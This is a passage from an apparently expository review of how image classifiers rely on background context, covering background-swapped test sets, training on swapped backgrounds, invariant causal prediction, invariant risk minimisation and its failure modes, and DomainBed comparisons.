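averaged over ten networks after rescaling. Each background then takes the label of the object that used to be in it. If the photograph originally showed a hen, the dataset treats other birds as near to that background, and the remaining ImageNet labels follow in order of distance.

All 35 models were less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the nearest 25 labels and the farthest 25, with a mean drop of 14.5. CLIP followed the same pattern.

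The tested models include eight of the ten networks that define the distance, so the result could be circular. Among several checks, Bersch and colleagues tested models from unrelated families, which still lost 13.3 points of accuracy on average. They also defined the distance using three networks trained without labels, each with a simple ImageNet classifier added, and accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points.

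But the steady decline depends on measuring distance through classifiers. When distance was based on how similar the pictures of two classes look, or how far apart the classes are in WordNet (a dictionary arranged as a tree of categories), accuracy fell and then rose again. The study therefore shows that models make more mistakes when the scene's original object belongs to a class that is far from the new object's class by the classifier-based measure, not that stranger scenes are always harder. The researchers have not compared this measure with human judgments of similarity, and it differs considerably from the keyword co-occurrence that Liao and colleagues use.

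On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, however, accuracy tended to rise with distance. The decline came mostly from natural scenes, while indoor and other human settings made up more of the exceptions. The researchers suggest that a stretch of sea creates stronger expectations than a table, on which almost anything might stand, but they have not tested this.

They also examined the internal processing of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, to see why it failed. It splits the image into 196 patches, processes them together and combines the results into one summary, which it uses to classify the image. The researchers applied the final classifier to each patch separately. In 14.1% of composites, which is about a third of the network's errors, the classifier gave the correct label for at least 20 patches but the network still gave the wrong answer. The correct label was among the network's top five answers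 in 98.7% of these cases.

To see if such errors were recoverable, the researchers swapped the network's first and second choices when the two were nearly tied, their classes were dissimilar, and the patches supporting the second were more tightly clustered. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points, correcting about ten answers for each one it made wrong. However, they had chosen the thresholds on the same pictures, and the unchanged rule raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers. So networks sometimes detect the object but fail to use that information. Most of the decline with distance, though, came from cases where the network recognised the object in few or no patches.

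### Can the editing produce the result?

All these tests use edited pictures, so a network might be reacting to signs of the editing rather than to the background. The most obvious sign is the edge around a pasted object. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), which trained object detectors on pasted pictures, found that even subtle edges made the detectors much worse. It therefore pasted the same object onto the same background several times with different kinds of blending, so that the detectors could not use the edge as a clue.

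Bad edges do less harm to a test if they are equally bad in all the pictures compared, which is the reason for using MIXED-SAME. Bersch and colleagues instead measured how sharply brightness and colour changed at the object's outline, using a separate sample of 30,000 composites. Adjusting for this left the decline almost unchanged. They also compared 18 other properties, such as the object's size and position, and none varied much with distance.

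Differences between the cut-outs mattered more. Some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others on any background. When the researchers allowed for this, along with position, size and the difficulty of each background, the average fall from the nearest labels to the farthest shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of distance itself. It may still include the effect of visual mismatches between a particular object and scene, such as lighting from different sides, which the researchers could not separate from mismatches in meaning.

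Leftover objects cause the opposite problem by making the background look more informative than it is. ImageNet's annotators did not always mark every object, so a picture of ants may still contain ants after the marked ones are removed. Sehwag and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing networks with one another, assuming that such mistakes affect all networks. The assumption is doubtful, because a better network may be better at recognising the remaining ants, which would make it look more dependent on the background than it is. Xiao and colleagues removed pictures with leftover objects from their test set by hand.

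A removed object can also leave information behind in the shape of its hole. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds and tested it on pictures with only a background. It scored about 23%, roughly twice the rate of guessing, apparently because the size of the covered rectangle was a clue to the class. They covered the hole with copies of the background rather than filling it in with a neural network, which might have learned that a gap in a picture of a flower usually holds an insect and put one back.

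Most newer studies use neural networks for filling because the results look more natural. Bersch and colleagues had a person supervise each fill, because automatic filling often left duplicated textures or pieces of the object. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studied pictures in which an image generator had redrawn one region, and found that the generator had also slightly altered the rest. Programs that detect AI-made images flagged 89% of these pictures, but only 11% once the researchers had restored the original pixels outside the redrawn region. A generator that redraws only the background may therefore also change the object, so the experimenter should paste the original object back.

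Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, avoid cutting and pasting by generating whole pictures with StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control one visible feature each. They change a single setting and watch the classifier's output. If the classifier detects glasses, changing the eyebrows or the sunlight should make no difference, so a large change in the output counts as a failure. The pictures have no pasted edges and look more natural than composites, but the object is not guaranteed to be the same in each, because the settings are not perfectly separate. For example, changing the glasses may also alter the eyebrows slightly.

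### Training on swapped backgrounds

The same editing can produce training pictures. If a network sees each object on many unrelated backgrounds, the background no longer predicts the label, and ordinary training has no reason to use it. In place of the average loss over the original photographs, the developer minimises the average loss over composites:

minimise over f: (1/n) · Σᵢ E_b[ ℓ(f(oᵢ, b), yᵢ) ]

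where oᵢ is the object in picture i, yᵢ is its label, and E_b is the average over backgrounds drawn without regard to the label.

Xiao and colleagues tried this by training a ResNet-50 on MIXED-RAND. The table shows its percentage accuracy alongside that of networks trained on two other versions of the same pictures.

| Trained on | ORIGINAL | MIXED-SAME | MIXED-RAND | MIXED-NEXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
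| ORIGINAL | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
| MIXED-SAME | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 |
| MIXED-RAND | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 |

Training on random backgrounds closed the background gap and raised accuracy on MIXED-RAND by 18 points, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 13 points. Most of that drop seems to come from training only on crude composites, because the network trained on MIXED-SAME also lost 11 points on ordinary photographs, even though it still relied heavily on backgrounds. Giving up the background's information may account for only about 2 points.

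If so, better editing should reduce this drawback, and some later work is consistent with that. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) swapped backgrounds while training networks without labels. This gave large gains on ImageNet-9 and smaller gains on ImageNet-v2, a newer test set of ordinary photographs. *ForAug* (2025) fills the space left by each object with neutral scenery and gives priority to backgrounds that do not suggest the original label. Preparing ImageNet this way took just under 30 hours, about twice as long as training one medium-sized network, but developers can reuse the results.

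Getting masks was long the main obstacle, since few datasets include them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* presents AutoBackSwap, which needs only a few hundred. For the Waterbirds composites, one person spent about four hours marking the bird in 287 pictures on a coarse grid. A small network trained on these found the birds in the other pictures, a second network filled the holes left by removing the birds, and the program recombined birds and backgrounds throughout training.

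The method's main advantage is that it works when the training data contain no exceptions to the usual pairing. With every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, ordinary training reached 33.4% accuracy in the worst group, and AutoBackSwap reached 92.2%. The next best method, which had exact masks for every picture, reached 79.1%. But the Waterbirds test pictures are composites, like the ones AutoBackSwap trains on. Spawrious is a fairer test because each of its pictures, showing dogs in various landscapes, was generated as a single image. AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy on Spawrious from 50.7% to 78.0% in one setting and made no real difference in the easiest (89.1% and 88.9%).

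The quality of the mask mattered more than the quality of the filling. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy in the worst group by only about 2 points. A mask that included too much did little harm, but one that missed parts of the bird reduced accuracy sharply. Such a mask removes those parts from the bird and can leave them in the background, which is the leftover-object problem again.

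In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) use an image generator to draw four new backgrounds for each training picture from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". The network first learns to represent pictures of the same object similarly across different backgrounds, then learns the labels in a stage that concentrates on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, against 89.6% without the first stage. On MetaShift, which consists of ordinary photographs, it was 81.7%, against 61.3% for ordinary training. The method used group labels that ordinary training does not have, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the new backgrounds.

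Swapping the background works only if the misleading clue is in the part of the picture that the program replaces. Lungs cut from one hospital's chest X-ray and pasted onto another's would still carry traces of the first hospital's scanner.

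## How does invariant risk minimisation test for invariance?

A test of predictive invariance compares how a model's features relate to the label in several environments. It needs only a record of which environment each example came from, not masks or edited pictures. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) builds this comparison into training. IRM developed from an older statistical test, which is easier to follow because it works on a short list of measured variables instead of pictures.

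### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) describes a method for finding which measured variables cause a quantity Y. The method relies on the fact that the distribution of Y given all of its direct causes, and no other variables, stays the same when other parts of the system change, as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. If a set of variables leaves out a cause or includes an effect of Y, the distribution of Y given that set often changes.

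In the linear version, a set of variables S is invariant if

Yᵉ = γ · Xᵉ_S + εᵉ for every environment e

Here Xᵉ_S stands for the values of the variables in S. The coefficients γ and the distribution of the error εᵉ are the same in every environment, and εᵉ is independent of Xᵉ_S.

The method tests every possible set of variables. In the faster of two versions that Peters and colleagues propose, it fits one regression per set to the pooled data and computes the residuals, the errors that remain. It rejects the set if the mean or variance of the residuals in one environment differs significantly from that in the others. After testing all the sets, it reports only the variables that appear in every set it has not rejected.

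*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with cows and camels in which someone has already measured three variables in each picture: the animal's body shape, the colour of the background, and the temperature or time of day. These variables can form eight sets, counting the empty one. Suppose shape always identifies the animal, background colour predicts it better in one country than in another, and one country has more cows. Then the four sets that include shape pass the test and the other four fail. Shape and colour pass together because colour adds nothing once the shape is known, so a method that stopped at the first set to pass might report colour as a cause. Shape is the only variable common to all four passing sets.

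Because of this last step, if each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, the answer contains no false causes with probability at least 1 − α. A false cause can get into the answer only if the method wrongly rejects the set of true causes, however many other sets it tests.

However, the method often identifies too few causes. If the two countries had the same proportion of cows, the label would have the same distribution in both, so the empty set would pass too. Because the empty set contains no variables, the method would then report no causes. The same happens when there is only one environment. More environments can rule out more sets and so reveal more of the causes, but a researcher can't create them simply by dividing up the data. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Dividing the data by something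 that Y affects can destroy the invariance the method tests for.

### Why the test does not work on pixels

Invariant causal prediction selects from the variables it is given, which in a photograph are pixels. The pixel in the centre may show a cow's flank in one picture and grass in the next, so no fixed set of pixel positions corresponds to the animal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out more generally that if every measurement mixes a cause of Y with an effect of Y, no subset of the measurements will isolate the cause. Arjovsky and colleagues add that causation presumably runs between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels.

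The number of sets is also a problem. Three variables give eight sets, but even a tiny picture of 28 by 28 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴, a number with 237 digits. A cleverer search is unlikely to help in general. Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relations, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

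The linear version would not suit images, because the relation between pixels and labels is far from linear. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) extends the test to nonlinear relations, but the error rate α, on which the rest of the method depends, is harder to guarantee for them.

### One classifier for every environment

IRM gives up choosing among existing variables and learns new ones. With Φ for the representation, as before, and w for the classifier on top of it, write Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for the risk of the two together in environment e. IRM is then the problem

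minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The top line is ordinary training. The condition below it imposes invariance by requiring that, given the features, no classifier fitted to a single environment does better there than the shared classifier. In the example of the two countries, a representation that records only the landscape fails this condition, because grass is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other.

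Both lines are necessary. A representation that discards the whole picture can satisfy the condition. If every environment has an equal mix of animals, the best prediction without any features is the same in all of them. The top line rules out this representation because it predicts badly.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, restates the condition as a statement about information. David Lopez-Paz is one of the four researchers who introduced IRM. With cross-entropy loss and no limit on the kind of classifier, he writes, the condition becomes

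Y ⊥ E | Φ(X)

which means that the label Y is independent of the environment E once the features are known. If someone already has the features of a picture, learning which country it came from should not change their estimate of whether it shows a cow.

### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three quantities, each generated from the one before:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

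Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁, a cause of Y, and X₂, an effect of Y. Like the background in an image, X₂ is an excellent predictor of Y, but changing it would not change Y. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

The best linear rule for predicting Y from X₂ has a coefficient equal to the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂. When σ² = 10, Y has a variance of 20, and X₂ has a variance of 21 because it is Y plus noise with variance 1. The covariance is 20, so the best coefficient is 20/21. When σ² = 20, the same calculation gives 40/41. The table compares this rule with the other possible rules, using expected squared errors calculated from the same equations.

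| Rule based on | Best coefficients, σ² = 10 | Best coefficients, σ² = 20 | Squared error, σ² = 10 | Squared error, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the rule based on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments. It also has by far the largest errors, so ordinary training will not produce it. ERM on the pooled data gives X₂ a coefficient of 15/16 and X₁ a coefficient of 1/16. This rule predicts Y well as long as X₂ continues to follow Y. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow environments where it does not, such as one where X₂ is fixed at a million. There the ERM rule would be wrong by more than 900,000, while the rule based on X₁ would do no worse than before.

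The example also shows why they wanted a different condition from the one in invariant causal prediction. The residuals of the X₁ rule have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the older test rejects X₁ even though its coefficient never changes. With enough data, it would reject every other set too. IRM with squared loss compares only the average value of Y given the features, so it allows Y to be noisier in some environments. That seems right for photographs, where some cameras produce pictures that are harder to classify.

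### From the condition to a penalty

The coefficients 20/21 and 40/41 are easy to compare because they come from a formula, but there is no such formula for a neural network. To check whether a representation meets the condition, a developer would have to train the best classifier for it in every environment, and repeat this at every step of training because the representation changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty that grows as the classifier gets further from optimal in each environment.

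The obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, fails even on the worked example. Suppose the representation passes on X₁ and c times X₂, and that w uses only X₁. The right answer is c = 0, which removes X₂. But as c approaches 0, the best classifier in each environment compensates by giving cX₂ a larger weight, so the distance grows without limit. It falls to zero only when c is exactly 0. Because training moves in small steps, this penalty would push c away from 0.

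Their solution was to measure a slope instead of a distance, and to stop varying w. Fixing w loses little, because the division of labour between Φ and w is arbitrary: doubling the features and halving the classifier's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Φ can therefore output the prediction itself, and w can be the number 1. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a single number is enough when everything is linear. The practical version of IRM, called IRMv1, is

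minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

λ sets how much weight the penalty has relative to the ordinary risk. If Φ has several outputs, the slope becomes a gradient with one entry for each output, and the penalty is its squared length. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRMv1 to text, emphasises that w is not a trainable part of the model. Training changes only Φ, and w is used only to calculate the slope.

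The slope at w = 1 measures how the risk in one environment changes as all the predictions there are multiplied by w. At w = 1 the predictions are unchanged, and at w = 1.1 they are 10% larger. With the usual loss functions, a graph of the risk against w is shaped like a bowl, so if it is flat at w = 1, no other multiplier would lower the risk in that environment. A downward slope means that larger predictions would lower the risk, and an upward slope means that smaller ones would. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) describes the penalty as a measure of how much the representation could be improved by rescaling itself.

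Now apply this to the rule Φ = (20/21)·X₂, which is the best use of X₂ when σ² = 10. The slope at w = 1 is

−2 · (20/21) · ( mean of X₂Y − (20/21) · mean of X₂² )

- When σ² = 10, the means are 20 and 21. The bracket is 20 − 20 = 0, so the penalty is 0.
- When σ² = 20, the means are 40 and 41. The bracket is about 0.95 and the slope about −1.81, so the penalty is about 3.3.

The slope is negative because the predictions are slightly too small for the noisier environment, where multiplying them by 1.024 would be best. For Φ = X₁ the slope is zero in both environments. Only two linear rules, predicting X₁ and always predicting 0, have no penalty in either environment. Predicting X₁ has the lower ordinary risk, since its squared errors add up to 30 across the two environments, compared with 60 for always predicting 0.

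Even with a penalty of 3.3, the X₂ rule has a lower IRMv1 objective than X₁ unless λ is more than about 8.5, because its squared errors add up to less than 2. With any finite λ, the solution is a compromise between low risk and invariance. The penalty is also not bowl-shaped as a function of Φ, so the result of training can depend on where it starts.

In classification, rescaling changes the network's confidence. A network that has learned only the landscape from the two countries' pooled pictures gives "cow" a probability of 85% whenever it sees grass. It is overconfident in the country where the landscape matches the animal 80% of the time, and underconfident where it matches 90% of the time. These errors cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training does not correct them. IRMv1 squares the slope in each country separately, so they can't cancel. If Φ outputs the log-odds of a cow and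 the loss is cross-entropy, the slopes are about 0.087 and −0.087. Each square is only about 0.0075, compared with an average loss of about 0.42. Here too, λ has to be large before the penalty has much influence.

IRMv1 checks only rescaling, so a network can pass even when some other change to its classifier would help in one environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple example where IRMv1 does worse than ERM for this reason.

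### Does invariance in training carry over?

The condition covers only the training environments, but a developer wants a model that works in new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance carries over to new environments when the relations are linear and the training environments are numerous and different enough. Their proof allows the data to be a linear mixture of causes and effects, with no separate variable for each cause, which is somewhat closer to pixel data.

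The proof has two limitations that matter for images. The number of environments it requires grows with the number of features, and it does not cover nonlinear networks. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to find a similar result for nonlinear networks but could not. In their experiments, two environments were often enough, but they leave open which problems need so few.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests the linear case on simulated data, extending the worked example to ten causes and ten effects. The three training environments had 1,000 examples each, and one of them was used to choose λ. Some runs scrambled the variables or added hidden ones. In most cases, IRMv1 recovered the true coefficients with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. It also did much better than invariant causal prediction, which tended to reject most of the true causes.

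### Coloured digits

Their only experiment with images is Colored MNIST, a modified version of the MNIST handwritten digits. They made each picture in the following steps:

1. Give the picture a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label, which the network must predict.
3. Choose a colour to match the final label, then switch it with a probability of 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
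4. Colour the picture red or green accordingly.

The table shows how often each clue, used alone, gives the right label.

| Clue | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The random flips in step 2 make colour a better clue than shape in training, so the most accurate rule on the pooled training data is to go by colour even when the shape disagrees. Without the flips, shape would identify the label perfectly, and a network could reach the lowest possible training loss by ignoring colour. Going by colour is right 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. The only sign of this problem in the training data is that the rule's accuracy differs between the two training environments, at 80% in one and 90% in the other.

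Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks with ERM and with IRMv1. For comparison, they trained a network with ERM on the pictures without colour. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Training environments (%) | Test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75 | 75 |
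| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the link between colour and label was reversed. IRMv1's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy came within about 6 points of that of a network that could not see colour. The only information IRMv1 had about which feature to ignore was which of the two training sets each image came from.

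Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance itself, since accuracy in a new environment measures it only indirectly. For each network, they plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output, with a separate curve for each environment. If the network were perfectly invariant, the curves would coincide. The curves for IRMv1 were closer together than those for ERM, but they separated at the extremes, where the network was most confident. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few pictures at the extremes to estimate such small differences. The accuracies also suggest that some dependence on colour remained, since IRMv1 did 4 points worse in the test than in training, while the network without colour did only half a point worse.

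Later experiments found the same effect, but the results varied more between runs. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) recreated the dataset and measured a test accuracy of 62.8% for IRMv1 and 10.5% for ERM. Across ten runs, the standard deviation for IRMv1 was almost 10 points, compared with 2.5 in the original experiment. Training to minimise the loss in the worse of the two environments reached only 15.2%, as expected, since colour is the best clue in both. They then replaced colour with small patches of noise whose position depended on the label. IRMv1 averaged 63.9% on these pictures, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. A single trained network could therefore do much worse than these averages.

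Choe and colleagues varied the dataset to find out what IRMv1 depends on. They kept the average probability of a switched colour at 0.2 and changed how much that probability differed between the two training environments. If it doesn't differ, no method can tell which clue is spurious, because shape and colour are both stable across the environments. IRMv1 did better than guessing once the difference reached 0.05, and its accuracy approached the 70.6% of a network trained without colour as the difference grew.

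They then made shape unstable too, by flipping more labels in one environment than in the other. IRMv1 still reached 70.4% accuracy when the two rates differed by 0.05, but only about 50% when they differed by 0.1, which was also the difference for colour. At larger differences, the network relied increasingly on colour, and its accuracy fell towards that of ERM. This follows from the definition, which mentions neither objects nor backgrounds. IRMv1 favours whichever clue has the steadier relation to the label in the training data, so it will ignore the background only if the background's relation to the label varies more than the object's.

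Colored MNIST is good evidence that comparing environments can steer a network away from a misleading clue, even when that clue is the strongest one available and nobody has identified it. Choe and colleagues got a similar result with film reviews in which the final punctuation mark was a clue to the label. When the clue was reversed, IRMv1 scored 61.4%, against 30.4% for ERM and 61.5% for a model trained on reviews without the clue.

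The Colored MNIST result is much weaker evidence about context. The dataset contains no photographs, only digits on plain black, and the misleading colour is on the digit itself, so it is a property of the object. The dataset has one spurious clue with two values, and the researchers varied that clue's reliability while keeping the reliability of shape fixed. Two wildlife cameras, however, differ in scenery, lighting, angle and mix of species all at once, and nobody can be sure that the animals' appearance is the steadiest clue. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that ERM would often be good enough for pictures labelled by people. Seven years later, Lopez-Paz wrote that the empirical evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited".

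## Can a model pass the invariant risk minimisation test and still depend on context?

A model can pass the test and still depend on context. Suppose we change the example of the two countries so that cows stand on grass, and camels on sand, 85% of the time in both. A network that uses only the landscape, and gives "cow" a probability of 85% whenever there is grass, has the right confidence in each country. Rescaling its predictions would not lower the risk in either, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero however large λ is. The network also meets the full IRM condition, because the probability of a cow given grass is the same in both environments. But it fails, as an ERM network would, in a third country where cattle stand on beaches. If the animal's shape is sometimes hard to make out, a network that uses both landscape and shape even scores better on the IRM objective than one that uses shape alone,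 because it has a lower risk and no added penalty.

IRM can reject a feature only if the feature's relation to the label differs between the training environments, as Choe and colleagues found with coloured digits. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* found the same with text classifiers. The researchers created misleading clues in three ways in each of three datasets, then reversed the clues in the test. When the two training environments did not differ, IRMv1 behaved like ERM. When they differed clearly, it beat ERM in all nine settings, by 7 to 58 points. But the researchers had built the environments to expose the clue, which nobody does for wildlife cameras. If every camera in a project stands in the same kind of meadow, the pictures may all share the same misleading link between background and label.

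### How many environments are enough?

A real scene has many features, and features that are unstable separately can be stable in combination. Take two features of the scenery, greenness and cloudiness, in two countries, each with as many cows as camels. Among images of each animal, each feature has a variance of 1, and its average is m for cows and −m for camels.

| | m for greenness | m for cloudiness | m for their sum |
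|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second country | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the features vary independently and follow a bell curve, the best weight for a feature is 2m divided by its variance. For greenness this is 4 in the first country and 2 in the second, so greenness fails the IRM test, and cloudiness fails in the same way. But their sum has a variance of 2 and a best weight of 3 in both countries. A classifier that uses only this sum passes the test and is right about 98% of the time, without any information about the animal. It would fail the test if a third country were added where m is 1 for both features, because the best weight for the sum there is 2. No other weighted combination of the two features would pass in all three countries.

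Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of this. In their model, each picture mixes stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, with d spurious features, whose averages and variance depend on the environment. Both kinds follow bell curves around averages set by the label. The mixing loses no information, and the researchers assume unlimited data from each of E environments. When the mixing and the representation are both linear, the result depends on which number is larger:

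- If E is greater than d, every useful representation that passes the test ignores the spurious features, barring rare coincidences.
- If E is d or less, and the averages in the different environments are linearly independent, some representation passes while using d + 1 − E dimensions of the spurious features. It also has a lower risk than the best predictor based on stable features alone.

In the second case, IRM will select a predictor that uses the spurious features, because it minimises risk among the predictors that pass. The theorem already assumes unlimited data, so a larger dataset would not prevent this.

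This requirement is hard to meet with photographs. Beery and colleagues trained on images from ten cameras, which would be enough for at most nine spurious dimensions, and scenery, light and camera angle surely vary in more ways than that. Fewer cameras might be needed if only a few of those dimensions are misleadingly linked to the label. But a developer would have to know this in advance, and IRM was attractive mainly because nobody had to identify the misleading clue.

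### Passing only on familiar backgrounds

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a different problem for nonlinear models such as neural networks. They constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features when a picture's spurious features are close to those typical of some training environment. Otherwise, it uses all the features, with the same weights as ERM.

When there are many spurious dimensions, almost every training picture lies close to what is typical of its environment. The predictor therefore ignores context on nearly all the training data, and its penalty is tiny. With 100 such dimensions, one version of the construction differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four training pictures in a million. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost no picture lies close to what was typical in training, so the predictor does what ERM would do. If the link between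 context and label is also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than 97% of pictures.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, not that training would produce it, and a network is unlikely to learn this exact rule. But it seems quite plausible that a network would learn a milder version, discounting the particular backgrounds in its training data without gaining a general ability to discount backgrounds. A low penalty on the training environments would not distinguish this from the general ability.

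*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the predictor memorise them. This limits the theorem, but pictures from fixed cameras in different places do barely overlap. Colored MNIST has the same red and green digits in every environment and changes only their proportions, so a network cannot treat the test pictures as unfamiliar. Success on Colored MNIST is therefore no evidence that IRM avoids this failure.

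### Rules that IRMv1 accepts and IRM rejects

The failures so far affect IRM itself. IRMv1 has a further weakness because it checks only rescaling. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* demonstrates this with a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two clues, shape and colour. The label is +1 or −1. Shape gives the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour gives the wrong label 20% of the time in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

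Two numbers, a and b, define a rule for this problem. When shape indicates +1, the rule outputs a if colour agrees and b if colour disagrees. When shape indicates −1, its outputs have the opposite signs. The loss is half the squared error, and the IRMv1 row shows the solution when λ is infinite.

| Method | a | b | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
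| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRM correctly ignores colour, but IRMv1 depends on it even more than ERM does and has the highest test loss of the three.

To see why the rule passes, compare its outputs with the average label. When the clues agree, it outputs 0.96, but the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When they disagree, it outputs 0.29, but the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. Full IRM rejects the rule because these averages differ between environments. For squared loss, however, the slope in IRMv1 is zero whenever

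mean of (output²) = mean of (output × label)

In the first environment this condition is

0.74a² + 0.26b² = 0.70a + 0.10b

and in the second it is

0.70a² + 0.30b² = 0.65a + 0.15b

With a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, both sides are about 0.70 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second. They match because two errors cancel. The rule is slightly overconfident on the many pictures where the clues agree and very underconfident on the few where they disagree.

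More environments of the same kind would not help, because the rule passes however often colour is wrong, and IRMv1 still selects it as long as colour is wrong less than about 28% of the time on average. A stronger penalty would not help either, since raising λ in this example moves the solution steadily from the ERM rule towards the worse rule.

The practical damage is smaller than it looks from the table. All three rules follow shape when the clues disagree, so they assign identical labels and differ only in confidence. Their labels are right 90% of the time, even in the test. When the researchers trained ordinary networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

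Strict enforcement also works poorly with limited data. In another example with three environments, IRM could find the rule based on shape. But when the researchers changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might, the strict linear version could do no better than always predicting 0. A finite penalty tolerates some noise, but someone has to choose its size.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

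*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed that that choice matters a great deal. The paper introduced DomainBed, a set of experiments on domain generalisation, the usual name for training on several environments in order to do well in a new one. Both researchers had helped to create IRM, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

They compared nine methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they tested on each environment in turn after training on the others. Each method got 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of any penalty. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. For photographs and drawings, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and varied the training pictures by cropping, flipping and changing colours.

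They also compared three ways to choose among the 20 combinations. The first holds out a fifth of the pictures from each training environment and picks the network that does best on them. The second leaves out each training environment in turn, picks the settings that do best on the environments left out, and retrains on all the training environments. The third uses pictures from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, since a developer would not have those pictures, but it shows what a method could achieve with ideal settings.

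The table gives accuracy in the held-out environments. "Camera traps" is a dataset drawn from the pictures that Beery and colleagues used. The Colored MNIST figures average over all three environments, so they can't be compared with IRMv1's original results.

| Pictures used to choose settings | Method | Colored MNIST (%) | Camera traps (%) | Average of seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | ERM | 52.0 | 47.2 | 67.0 |
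| Training environments | IRM | 51.8 | 47.9 | 66.0 |
| One training environment left out | ERM | 34.2 | 46.2 | 63.8 |
| One training environment left out | IRM | 36.3 | 44.0 | 62.9 |
| Test environment | ERM | 58.5 | 52.7 | 68.9 |
| Test environment | IRM | 70.2 | 50.9 | 69.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than a point under any single way of choosing settings. IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST, but only when the researchers used test images to choose its settings. Colour strongly predicts the label in the two usual training environments, so a network that ignores it scores badly on images held out from them. Choosing settings by that score therefore selects networks that rely on colour, which IRM is meant to prevent.

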